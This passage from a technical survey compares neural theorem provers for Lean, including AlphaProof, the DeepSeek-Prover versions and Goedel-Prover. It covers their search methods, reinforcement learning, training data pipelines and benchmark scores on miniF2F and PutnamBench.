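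The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can keep training while it works on it. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini first writes variants of the target statement, guided by 791 examples. The variants include special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, analogous problems and steps of a proof. For instance, a variant of a claim about all positive integers might consider even integers or add a hypothesis. A separate program systematically changes the hypotheses and the goal.

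Lean checks that each variant is well formed, but not that it is true. The most promising variants then serve as examples for generating more, over as many as 15 rounds, until each target has hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of the trained network repeats the earlier cycle of search and learning on the target and its variants. Proofs of the easier variants change the network's weights, which may enable AlphaProof to prove the target. Once it does, the scheduler stops assigning that target and its variants.

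Unlike a longer search, test-time training changes which tactics the network tends to propose. BFS-Prover-V2's planner serves a similar purpose at much lower cost.

### The 2024 Olympiad and PutnamBench

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It failed to solve either of the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which is at the silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

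Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to refute each one within ten minutes. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

Each of the three proofs took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than contestants have. Hubert and colleagues don't give the number of chips, so the total computation is unknown.

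AlphaProof's best result on PutnamBench was 56.1%. Hubert and colleagues tested it on 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990, and used other PutnamBench problems in training. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a ByteDance paper on a competing system, wrongly describes the score as a result on the full benchmark. It also reports that AlphaProof used approximately 500 TPU-days per problem, which the Nature paper confirms. That figure is an average over all 189 problems, solved or not, so the whole test used about 94,500 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning did.

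Even with much less computation, AlphaProof solved far more problems than the provers it was compared with. With two TPU-minutes of search per problem, it solved 27.9% of the same 189 problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a whole-proof model, solved 5.3% with its largest budget. The two systems had very different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of tree search.

### What the search adds to sampling

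Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's scores rise with the computation spent on each problem. Their formal-imo benchmark contains 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads.

| Average computation per problem | formal-imo | PutnamBench, 189 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
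| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A 360-fold increase in search added 10.5 points on the first benchmark and 11.5 on the second, or between 1 and 1.5 points per doubling. This shows that more search helps, but not that search beats sampling. Repeated sampling also solves more problems with more attempts, and Hubert and colleagues don't report a run in which the same network writes proofs without the tree. They also scale up search partly by running several independent searches, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

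The benefit of test-time training is also uncertain, because the longest training run used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. If search scores kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of computation, 500 TPU-days of search alone would reach about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on the Putnam problems, only two or three points below the results with training. Search scores may well level off long before that, in which case training would account for more of the improvement. A search-only run at 50 TPU-days would help settle this.

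The gains also varied by subject. Hubert and colleagues report in their supplementary results that the longer search raised the formal-imo score from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. Even with 500 TPU-days of test-time training, the combinatorics score reached only 20.3%. More search seems to help much less when the network rarely proposes useful tactics.

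In REAP, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to run an AlphaProof-style search. It solved 79.9% of miniF2F's test problems within 32 searches, while a whole-proof model of the same size, from the Kimina-Prover series, solved 76.6% within 32 attempts. But each REAP search could run 8,192 simulations, and a separate model with eight billion parameters supplied relevant Mathlib theorems. Pythagoras-Prover, a whole-proof model with four billion parameters, solved 86.1% within 32 attempts. These results don't show an advantage for tree search, but they do show that it need not take much compute, since REAP's run of the whole miniF2F test took about three hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 24 GPU-minutes per problem.

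*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the top systems on the PutnamBench leaderboard were mostly agents that write whole proofs and revise them. The paper classes Aristotle with AlphaProof as a tree-search prover, though Aristotle adds informal reasoning between steps.

The proofs that search finds are also used to train the network. The final AlphaProof network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Wang and colleagues found that as their model trained, its proofs took fewer steps, but each step did more, often combining several operations and calls to automatic solvers.

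AlphaProof's reward may encourage the same habit, since it subtracts one point per tactic regardless of the tactic's length. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad has two tactics. The first introduces a known inequality between weighted means, and the second proves the rest by calling `nlinarith`, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, with a list of hints. A search with steps this large visits few intermediate states, so on such problems it is close to sampling short whole proofs.

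## DeepSeek-Prover: whole proofs, resumed proofs and subgoals

AlphaProof and BFS-Prover run Lean after every tactic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with whole-proof generation instead. Its three open provers differ in how they use Lean's report when a proof fails. DeepSeek-Prover-V1, from May 2024, discards the proof. V1.5, from August 2024, keeps the part before the first error and continues from there. V2, from April 2025, discards failed proofs again, but DeepSeek built some of its training data by having Lean check proofs piece by piece. V1.5 is the most useful of the three for comparing designs, because DeepSeek ran the same model with and without tree search on equal budgets. The 2024 scores are otherwise out of date, since a small free model has now solved all of miniF2F.

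### V1: Lean as a filter

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes V1, a model with seven billion parameters. (Huajian Xin, the lead author, is not the Xin who led the work on BFS-Prover-V2.) The model samples many complete proofs of a theorem and receives no error messages or proof states, so a failed attempt has no effect on the next one.

Most of the work went into training data. The researchers collected 869,659 competition and textbook-style problems from the web and had the model translate them into Lean. Many translations were too easy, so the model graded them and the researchers dropped those with the two lowest of five grades. Other translations had contradictory hypotheses. One assumed that a determinant with first row a, b, c has the same value D for all non-zero a, b and c. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three are 1 and 12 when a is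 2 instead, so no such D exists. Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from that hypothesis. The researchers therefore had the model try to prove `False` from each statement's hypotheses, and discarded the statements for which it succeeded. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

At least 20% of the translated statements were still false after filtering, and a prover can waste all its attempts trying to prove a false one. V1 therefore tried to prove each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when it found either proof. AlphaProof's training later used the same idea. V1's training set also included the proofs of negations. Over four rounds of expert iteration, the miniF2F score rose from 34.0% to 46.3% with 128 attempts per problem. The final dataset held about eight million statements with proofs.

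V1 solved 30.0% of miniF2F's test problems with a single attempt at each, 46.3% with 64 attempts and 50.0% with 65,536, compared with 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search. Going from 64 to 65,536 attempts solved only nine more problems. If V1 could solve a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it would almost certainly solve it within 65,536, so its chance of solving most of the 122 remaining problems on any one try must have been much lower than that. Sampling more proofs from the same model was therefore not a promising way to solve them.

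### V1.5: cutting a proof at its first error

When a whole-proof model predicts an intermediate goal wrongly, it aims the tactics that follow at a goal that doesn't exist. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* with a procedure they call truncate-and-resume:

1. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it. If Lean accepts the proof, the work is done.
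2. If Lean reports errors, the program finds the first one and deletes everything from that point on.
3. The program keeps the valid tactics before the error and appends Lean's proof state at that point, written as a comment.
4. The model reads the partial proof with its comment and writes the rest of the proof, which goes back to Lean.

In the earlier example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, the model correctly proved a = 2 and then claimed that b = 2. The program would delete the false claim and everything after it, and the model would continue from this text:

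```lean
theorem diff_squares (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3 := by
  have ha : a = 2 := by linarith
  /- tactic state:
  a b : ℝ
  hsum : a + b = 3
  hdiff : a - b = 1
  ha : a = 2
  ⊢ a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3
  -/
```

The comment lists what the model can use and what it still has to prove. The program uses the error message only to find where to cut the proof. The model receives neither the message nor the deleted text, so it may well write b = 2 again. A repair loop gives the model both the failed proof and the error message.

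The researchers give the example of a problem about the roots of a polynomial over the complex numbers. The model correctly split it into two cases, then tried to finish the first with `linarith`. Lean rejected this because `linarith` needs numbers with a suitable ordering, which the complex numbers lack. Another continuation used `linear_combination`, which only adds and scales equations, and Lean accepted it. Discarding the whole proof because of the `linarith` line would have thrown away a correct argument.

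An ordinary model has rarely seen proof states inside Lean files, so DeepSeek trained V1.5 to use them. In proofs that Lean had accepted, the researchers inserted the true state as a comment after individual tactics. The model learned to predict both the text of the state and the tactics that followed it. The researchers also added explanations in ordinary language, written by a larger DeepSeek model, before the proof and between its steps. V1.5 can therefore run in two modes, writing either Lean code with such reasoning as comments or Lean code alone.

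### RMaxTS: choosing where to resume

The last valid tactic is not always the best place to resume. A proof can go wrong well before Lean reports an error, for instance by deleting a hypothesis that it will need. V1.5 therefore keeps all its partial proofs in a tree of proof states, and a search algorithm called RMaxTS decides which node to continue from. One round works as follows:

1. The program starts at the theorem. At each node it either moves to one of the node's children or stops there, whichever has the highest score.
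2. Where it stops, the model receives the partial proof and its state and writes the rest of the proof.
3. Lean checks the result. If the proof passes, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the program cuts the new text at the first error and adds the states before the error to the tree as a chain of nodes. It reuses a node if the same state already exists there.
5. The round earns a reward of 1 if it added at least one new node and 0 if it added none. The program updates the scores along the path it took.

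Several different tactics can lead to the same state. The program stores them together and picks one at random when it builds the prompt.

The researchers reward the search for reaching states it hasn't seen, whether or not those states help prove the theorem. They borrowed this idea from RMax, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. If they rewarded only finished proofs, every round would earn 0 until one succeeded, and by then the search would be over.

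The score for choosing option a at node s is

score(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a) + √( 2 ln(Σ_b N(s, b)) / N(s, a) ),

where b runs over all the options at s. If the program has chosen a at s on n earlier occasions, with rewards R₁, …, R_n, then

W(s, a) = γⁿ⁻¹R₁ + γⁿ⁻²R₂ + … + R_n and N(s, a) = 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, with γ = 0.99.

The first term of the score is the share of rounds that found something new, with recent rounds counting for more. The second is a bonus for options the program has seldom tried. Without the discount γ, W would be a plain sum of the rewards and N a plain count, and the score would be the standard UCB1 formula. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 further choices of the same option.

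The discount is there because new states become harder to find as a branch fills up. Suppose that option A found a new state in each of its first 100 rounds and none in the next 100, while option B has found one in every fifth of its 50 rounds. Under UCB1, A scores 0.73 and B 0.67, so the program returns to a branch that has stopped producing anything. With the discount, A drops to 0.60 and B rises to 0.70, and the program switches to B. (Anyone who reimplements the search should follow the formula, since the published pseudocode has the reward the wrong way round.)

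New states are a poor measure of progress, though. A tactic that proves the useless fact 1 = 1 adds a hypothesis, so it creates a new state and gets the same reward as the key step of a proof. AlphaProof's value function, by contrast, estimates how much of a proof is left. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose training a critic, a model that would judge incomplete proofs and cut off bad branches.

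### Sampling and search on equal budgets

In the conference version of *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain how they counted attempts. Sampling uses one unit of budget for each complete proof, and RMaxTS uses one for each time the model continues a partial proof. Either way, the model generates once and Lean checks once. A budget of 16 × 6,400 means 102,400 independent proofs for sampling, or 16 separate trees with 6,400 rounds each for RMaxTS. The two budgets therefore match in number of samples. These are the miniF2F test scores for the same trained model:

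| Samples per problem | Whole-proof sampling | RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 (4 × 6,400) | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 (16 × 6,400) | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| 204,800 (32 × 6,400), half of them without written reasoning | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The first row is an average over 16 runs, the second is an average over four, and the others come from single runs. The paper's headline score for tree search, 63.5%, uses twice the budget of the 60.2% that DeepSeek quotes for sampling. At the same budget as sampling, tree search scores 62.7%, so that is the fair comparison.

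That difference is 147 problems against 153. A gap of six problems in a single run is weak evidence, but other results also favor RMaxTS. At 25,600 samples the gap is 1.2 percentage points, about twice the standard deviation between runs. In 14 comparisons at 25,600 samples or more, with and without reinforcement learning and with different prompts, RMaxTS was ahead in 13 and tied in one, though some of these comparisons probably share samples. On ProofNet's test problems, it scored 25.3% compared with 23.7%, a gain of three problems. Tree search seems to give a small but real benefit only with thousands of samples.

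All six extra miniF2F problems came from the easier parts of the benchmark. Five were textbook-style exercises in algebra and number theory, and the sixth was a custom algebra problem. Both methods solved 24 of the 80 competition problems, including two of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. If checking intermediate steps mainly helped with long and difficult proofs, the gains should have appeared on the competition problems.

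RMaxTS generates less text per sample than whole-proof sampling because it reuses the start of a proof. The model wrote an average of 245 tokens per sample, compared with 496 for a complete proof. With the same number of tokens, whole-proof sampling could have made about twice as many attempts. The table suggests that this wouldn't have closed the gap, since sampling reached 61.1% with 204,800 attempts, while the search reached 62.7% with half as many. However, the search requires the model to read a longer prompt and Lean to receive the old part of the proof again along with the new part. The largest search used 48 GPUs and about 2,000 processors for up to 48 hours, or around nine GPU-hours per problem.

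All the absolute scores may be slightly high, because the researchers repeatedly measured the model's sampling score on the miniF2F test set during training and kept the version that did best. They evaluated that version again with fresh samples, which removes luck in the sampling but not the effect of choosing a model that suits these particular problems. The comparison between the two methods should be less affected, because both used the same model and the selection favored sampling if anything.

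### Which parts of the search helped

Xin and colleagues also removed parts of RMaxTS one at a time:

| Version | 25,600 samples | 102,400 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| RMaxTS with no reward for new states | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| RMaxTS with UCB1, so no discount | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| RMaxTS with no proof state in the prompt | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% | 62.7% |

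All the reduced versions did about as well as plain sampling. At the larger budget, they solved one or two more problems than sampling, while the full search solved six more. The single runs are too noisy to rank the parts of the search, but the averages at 25,600 samples show the same pattern.

The version without proof states still cut each proof at the first error and continued from the valid code, but it did almost no better than starting each proof from scratch. So a prefix that Lean has accepted seems to help the model little unless the model also sees what remains to be proved. This fits the earlier point that Lean can accept a tactic that doesn't help finish the proof.

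One proof that the search found shows how the state can help. The task is to prove that (9x² sin² x + 4)/(x sin x) is at least 12 when x is between 0 and π. The partial proof had multiplied out the denominator, and the comment gave the resulting goal, 12(x sin x) ≤ 9(x² sin² x) + 4. The model rearranged this in a comment of its own, recognized the square of 3x sin x − 2 and finished the proof in one line. However, the researchers also print a two-line proof of the same theorem that the model wrote in one go, with no state from Lean. On short problems, the model could often predict the state well enough without Lean.

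### GRPO: learning from a group of verdicts

The model in these comparisons had also learned from Lean's verdicts through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. For each theorem, the model writes a group of 32 proofs. A proof earns a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training program then gives each proof an advantage,

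Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and adjusts the model so that proofs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for drifting far from where it started. Many reinforcement-learning methods need a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs no value function.

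If one proof in the group passes, the mean reward is 1/32 and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The successful proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, or about +5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18. The advantages depend only on the number of successes:

| Accepted proofs out of 32 | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
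| 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

A single success among 32 proofs therefore has a large effect on the model, while each of the 31 failures has a small one. If all 32 proofs fail, or all pass, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

To avoid such groups, the researchers kept only theorems from the earlier training set that the model could already prove some of the time, about 4,500 in all. If the model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, all 32 proofs will fail about 72% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, that falls to about 3%. The drawback is that the model gets no practice on the problems it most needs to learn.

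GRPO also gives every token in a proof the same advantage, so it does not use the error position that Lean reports.

In V1.5, reinforcement learning raised the score from 57.4% to 60.2% at 102,400 samples, without tree search. Adding RMaxTS, the tree search, to the version without reinforcement learning raised it to 59.0%, and using both raised it to 62.7%. Training on whether Lean accepted a proof therefore added more than searching with Lean's proof states (2.8 points compared with 1.6). Training is also done only once, whereas the search must be run on every problem.

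### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

For V2, DeepSeek wanted to learn from problems that its prover couldn't solve at all. It drew on a method from 2022 that splits a theorem into smaller claims. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, worked with Isabelle, another proof assistant, and divided the task into three stages:

- **Draft.** A person or a language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
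- **Sketch.** A language model turns the draft into a formal proof that states the main intermediate claims but leaves out their proofs.
- **Prove.** An automatic prover tries to fill each gap. If it fills them all, Isabelle checks the complete proof.

One example is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square, showing that 28a² − 10a + 25/28 equals 28(a − 5/28)² and so can't be negative. Since 25/28 is less than 1, 28a² − 10a + 1 can't be negative either, which proves the claim. The sketch states these facts in order, and the automatic prover handles the algebra between them.

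The prover was Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several older automatic provers, together with 11 common tactics. It solved 20.9% of miniF2F's test problems without sketches. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs, and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. A draft doesn't have to be correct as long as it leads to a useful sketch, because the formal check catches its mistakes.

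The informal proofs account for only part of the rise from 20.9% to 39.3%, because the system could also try 100 sketches per problem. When Jiang and colleagues removed the informal proofs but kept the sketches, the score was still 34.0%, about five points lower. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting the theorem and trying many splits. Without the automatic prover to fill the gaps, the score fell to 30.3%.

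### V2: subgoals as training data

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, adapted this method to Lean and used it mainly to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, was good at planning proofs but struggled to write complete ones in Lean. The researchers therefore asked it to reason about a theorem in ordinary language and then write a sketch in which each intermediate claim is a `have` statement ending in `sorry`. For the running example, a sketch might look like this:

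```lean
theorem diff_squares (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3 := by
  have ha : a = 2 := by sorry
  have hb : b = 1 := by sorry
  have hfinal : a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3 := by sorry
  exact hfinal
```

A program turns each claim, or subgoal, into a separate theorem, and a much smaller prover with seven billion parameters tries to prove it. The smaller model can make many attempts with the compute DeepSeek-V3 would need for one. Once the prover has proved every subgoal, the program replaces the `sorry` markers with these proofs to complete the proof of the original theorem.

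The program can write each subgoal as a theorem in two ways. Here they are for the claim that b = 1:

```lean
-- the original hypotheses only
theorem hb_alone (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    b = 1 := by sorry

-- with the earlier subgoal as an extra hypothesis
theorem hb_after (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1)
    (ha : a = 2) : b = 1 := by sorry
```

The version that assumes the earlier subgoal is usually easier, because the prover can build on that subgoal. The researchers use this version to assemble complete proofs, and they use both versions as training problems. A false subgoal such as a = 5 would make the second theorem's hypotheses contradictory, but this would not produce an invalid complete proof, because the prover could not prove that a = 5.

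Subgoals help with the problem that V1.5's training left open. Even if the model can't prove a theorem, it may be able to prove several of its subgoals, and it can learn from each one it proves. The researchers compare this to AlphaProof's test-time training on variants, though V2's subgoals come from a plan for the proof itself.

The researchers also used the assembled proofs as training data. They selected problems that the small prover couldn't solve directly but for which it had proved every subgoal. They joined each complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to split the theorem, which produced only a few hundred examples of how to move from an informal plan to a proof that Lean accepts. They trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters on these examples and a larger set of plain proofs from expert iteration.

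Reinforcement learning came next, again with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. Each round used 256 problems with 32 proofs each. The researchers noticed that the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so early in training they added a consistency reward that penalized proofs for leaving out any of the planned `have` statements. They say this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps, but they don't report a comparison with and without it. Few other rewards in these systems depend on how a proof is organized as well as on whether it passes.

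### What V2 achieved

V2 has a mode that reasons at length before writing the proof and a mode that writes only Lean code. DeepSeek also trained a version with seven billion parameters, partly on the large model's output. These are the scores Ren and colleagues report on miniF2F's test problems:

| Model and mode | Average tokens per attempt | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@1024 | pass@8192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
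| 7B, code only | 443 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 4,489 | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| 671B, code only | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| 671B, with reasoning | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |

The best score is 88.9%, or 217 of the 244 problems, including ten of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reasoning makes each of the large model's attempts about nine times as long, but the model can solve more problems with fewer tokens in total. With reasoning, it solves 82.4% of the problems in 32 attempts, which take about 216,000 tokens, compared with 78.3% in 8,192 attempts and about 6.2 million tokens without reasoning.

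During training, the sketching pipeline, which pairs DeepSeek-V3 with the small prover, solved 220 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's validation set. The finished large model solved only two more, with up to 8,192 attempts on each remaining problem. These results show that a weak prover can do a lot when a stronger model plans the proof. They don't show that the pipeline is as strong as the large model, because the small prover had trained on these problems and their subgoals over many rounds.

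On PutnamBench, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems (7.4%) with 1,024 attempts each. It had solved 22 with 32 attempts and 33 with 128, so more sampling was still helping. The small model in code-only mode solved 13 problems that the large one missed, often by using unusual facts about the sizes of sets. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected skill. Their combined total of 62 may be too high, because some V2 proofs that passed the check later turned out to rely on a flaw.

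The researchers also compared formal and informal mathematics on 15 recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. V2 proved six of them in Lean. DeepSeek-V3, working in ordinary language, solved eight when the most common answer among 16 responses was taken as its final answer. These tasks differ because V2 was given each answer and had to prove it, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answer but its reasoning was not checked.

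### Why V2 has no tactic search

V2 dropped RMaxTS. It writes a whole proof in each attempt, and Lean checks that proof once. Ren and colleagues don't explain the change, but they name an AlphaProof-like system as their next goal, so they may not have rejected search in principle.

V2's longer reasoning may be part of the reason. V1.5 wrote its comments next to the tactics they explained, so a program could cut a proof in the middle and keep the reasoning for the part that remained. V2 does most of its reasoning before it writes any Lean. If the proof failed halfway through, the program would have to either keep or discard a long plan that may be wrong. The benefit of RMaxTS had also been small compared with what better training could offer.

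Comparing the two small models gives a rough idea of the difference. V2's seven-billion-parameter model starts from the same base model as V1.5. Writing only code, it solved 68.0% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts, while V1.5 solved 62.7% with tree search and 102,400 samples. DeepSeek tested V2 on a corrected version of miniF2F, which may explain a little of the gap. The rest comes from training, which again used Lean to decide which proofs to keep.

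## Goedel-Prover: training on verified proofs and repairing failed ones

Goedel-Prover is a series of open provers from a group led by Princeton University. The first version, from February 2025, learned only from proofs that Lean had accepted and received no error messages. It started from the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, so comparing the two gives a good idea of the effect of training on more verified proofs. The second version, from August 2025, also learned to revise failed proofs using Lean's messages.

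### Expert iteration as an algorithm

Expert iteration needs many formal statements but no human-written proofs. In the version that Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Goedel-Prover*, the loop runs as follows:

1. Two language models translate about 928,000 informal problems into Lean, each writing eight versions of every problem. A program discards the versions that don't compile with `sorry` as the proof, and another model discards those that seem to differ in meaning from the original. One surviving version from each translator joins the set of statements.
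2. The current prover writes 16 complete proofs of every statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 does this the first time.
3. Lean checks all the proofs.
4. If Lean accepts any proofs of a statement, the program keeps one of them, chosen at random.
5. The researchers train the base model on all the proofs collected so far. The resulting prover goes back to step 2.

The researchers added statements in stages. At its largest, the set held 1.64 million translated statements and 140,000 from Lean Workbook, an existing collection of competition-style problems. A round of that size produces about 28 million proofs. Generating them took six hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 processors, or roughly ten processor-seconds per proof. One training pass took 12 hours on four GPUs.

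The finished model solved 57.6% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose training included reinforcement learning. With 25,600 independent attempts per problem it reached 64.7%, about five points more than DeepSeek reached using tree search with the same number of samples. On PutnamBench it solved seven of 644 problems with 512 attempts each.

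### How many problems each round solved

Lin and colleagues recorded how many statements had a proof in the training set at each stage. The counts are cumulative, and each percentage is a share of the translated statements available at that stage.

| Round | Translated statements | Translated statements proved | Lean Workbook statements proved, of 140,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 20,600 |
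| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 (52%) | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 (48%) | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 (60%) | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 (48%) | 25,400 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 (49%) | 27,000 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 (50%) | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 (54%) | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 (56%) | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 (57%) | 30,300 |

The number of proofs grew most in rounds 4 and 7, when the researchers added new statements. When the set stayed the same, growth slowed quickly, from 10,700 new proofs in round 5 to 6,700 in round 6. Progress is easiest to see on Lean Workbook because its statements never changed. Nine more rounds raised the number proved from 20,600 to 30,300, and 78% of the statements still had no proof.

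### What the loop discards

The loop keeps at most one proof per statement, so fewer than a million of the 28 million proofs from a large round can enter the training set. It discards every failed proof, along with Lean's error messages.

Problems the prover never solves contribute nothing either, and 16 attempts are few for a hard one. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a round has a 15% chance of finding a proof. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and ten rounds would still fail about 85% of the time. The loop is unlikely to solve such a problem until training on other problems raises the prover's success rate.

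Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people found translation errors in over 80% of a sample of the unsolved problems. Two examples in the first Goedel-Prover paper seem to show the same fault, although the researchers present them as differences in style. In each, the prover solved one translation of a problem several times in 16 tries but never solved the other.

One of the unsolved versions assumes that the base-10 logarithm of x is negative and concludes that x lies between 0 and 1. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as that of its absolute value, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample. The other concludes that a coefficient a equals 0, but it uses a in a hypothesis before declaring it. Lean would normally treat the a in the hypothesis and the declared a as different variables, so the conclusion would be about an arbitrary number. Unlike the training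 of DeepSeek-Prover-V1 and AlphaProof, the loop did not include trying to prove a statement's negation.

Lin and colleagues also tried to solve harder problems by splitting them into subgoals. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a proof sketch, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 made 32 attempts at each subgoal. This solved 76 of miniF2F's 244 validation problems. The prover alone could solve 158, including all but one of those 76. Two months later, DeepSeek got far better results from a similar method, using a small prover that had been trained on subgoals.

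Most of the improvement was on competition problems. On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, Goedel-Prover scored 15.2%, slightly below DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's 16.0%. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern on a benchmark of undergraduate and graduate mathematics, where Goedel-Prover solved 10.6% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 11.3%. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 21.9%.

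### Scaffolded data in V2

For the second version, Lin and colleagues generated new problems near the limit of what the model could solve. They produced this "scaffolded data" in two ways.

The first way uses failed proofs. Lean has a tactic called `extract_goal` that turns the goal at a given point, with its hypotheses, into a separate theorem. In the earlier example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, the model proved a = 2 and then failed to prove b = 2. The program could extract the failed goal and also write its negation:

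```lean
-- the goal left open by the failed proof
theorem extracted (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1)
    (ha : a = 2) : b = 2 := by sorry

-- its negation
theorem extracted_neg : ¬ ∀ (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3)
    (hdiff : a - b = 1) (ha : a = 2), b = 2 := by sorry
```

The values a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy all the hypotheses, so the first statement is false and the second is true. A failed attempt that the first version would have discarded can therefore produce a problem the model can solve. If the open goal had been true, it would have been an easier piece of the original theorem.

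The second way uses ordinary language. Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's general-purpose model, first tries to solve a problem informally. If the prover failed on the problem, Qwen writes simpler problems based on the main steps of its solution. If the prover succeeded, Qwen writes at least ten variants meant to be at least as hard, for instance by replacing a variable with a more complicated expression or moving from real to complex numbers. A translator puts the new problems into Lean. Qwen then judges each statement four times. The program drops statements judged too easy all four times, and it replaces a statement with its negation if most of the judgments are that it is false.

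The researchers also improved the translator, which correctly translated 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for the translator released with Kimina-Prover. They don't report results for a version of V2 trained without scaffolded data, so how much that data contributed to the final improvement is unknown.

Goedel-Prover-V2 comes in sizes of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3. It was first trained on verified proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including proofs from the 671-billion-parameter version, which it later outperformed despite being much smaller.

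### Revising a proof after Lean rejects it

V2 writes whole proofs, and it can revise them in a repair loop:

1. The model reasons about the theorem and writes a complete proof, using up to 30,000 tokens.
2. Lean checks the proof. If Lean accepts it, the attempt ends.
3. Otherwise, a program collects Lean's error messages and gives them to the model together with the failed proof and the reasoning behind it.
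4. The model works out what went wrong and writes a complete revised proof, which goes back to step 2.

In the main tests, Goedel-Prover-V2 could revise a failed proof twice, within a total of 40,000 tokens. It can change any part of the proof, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 kept the valid part and continued from there.

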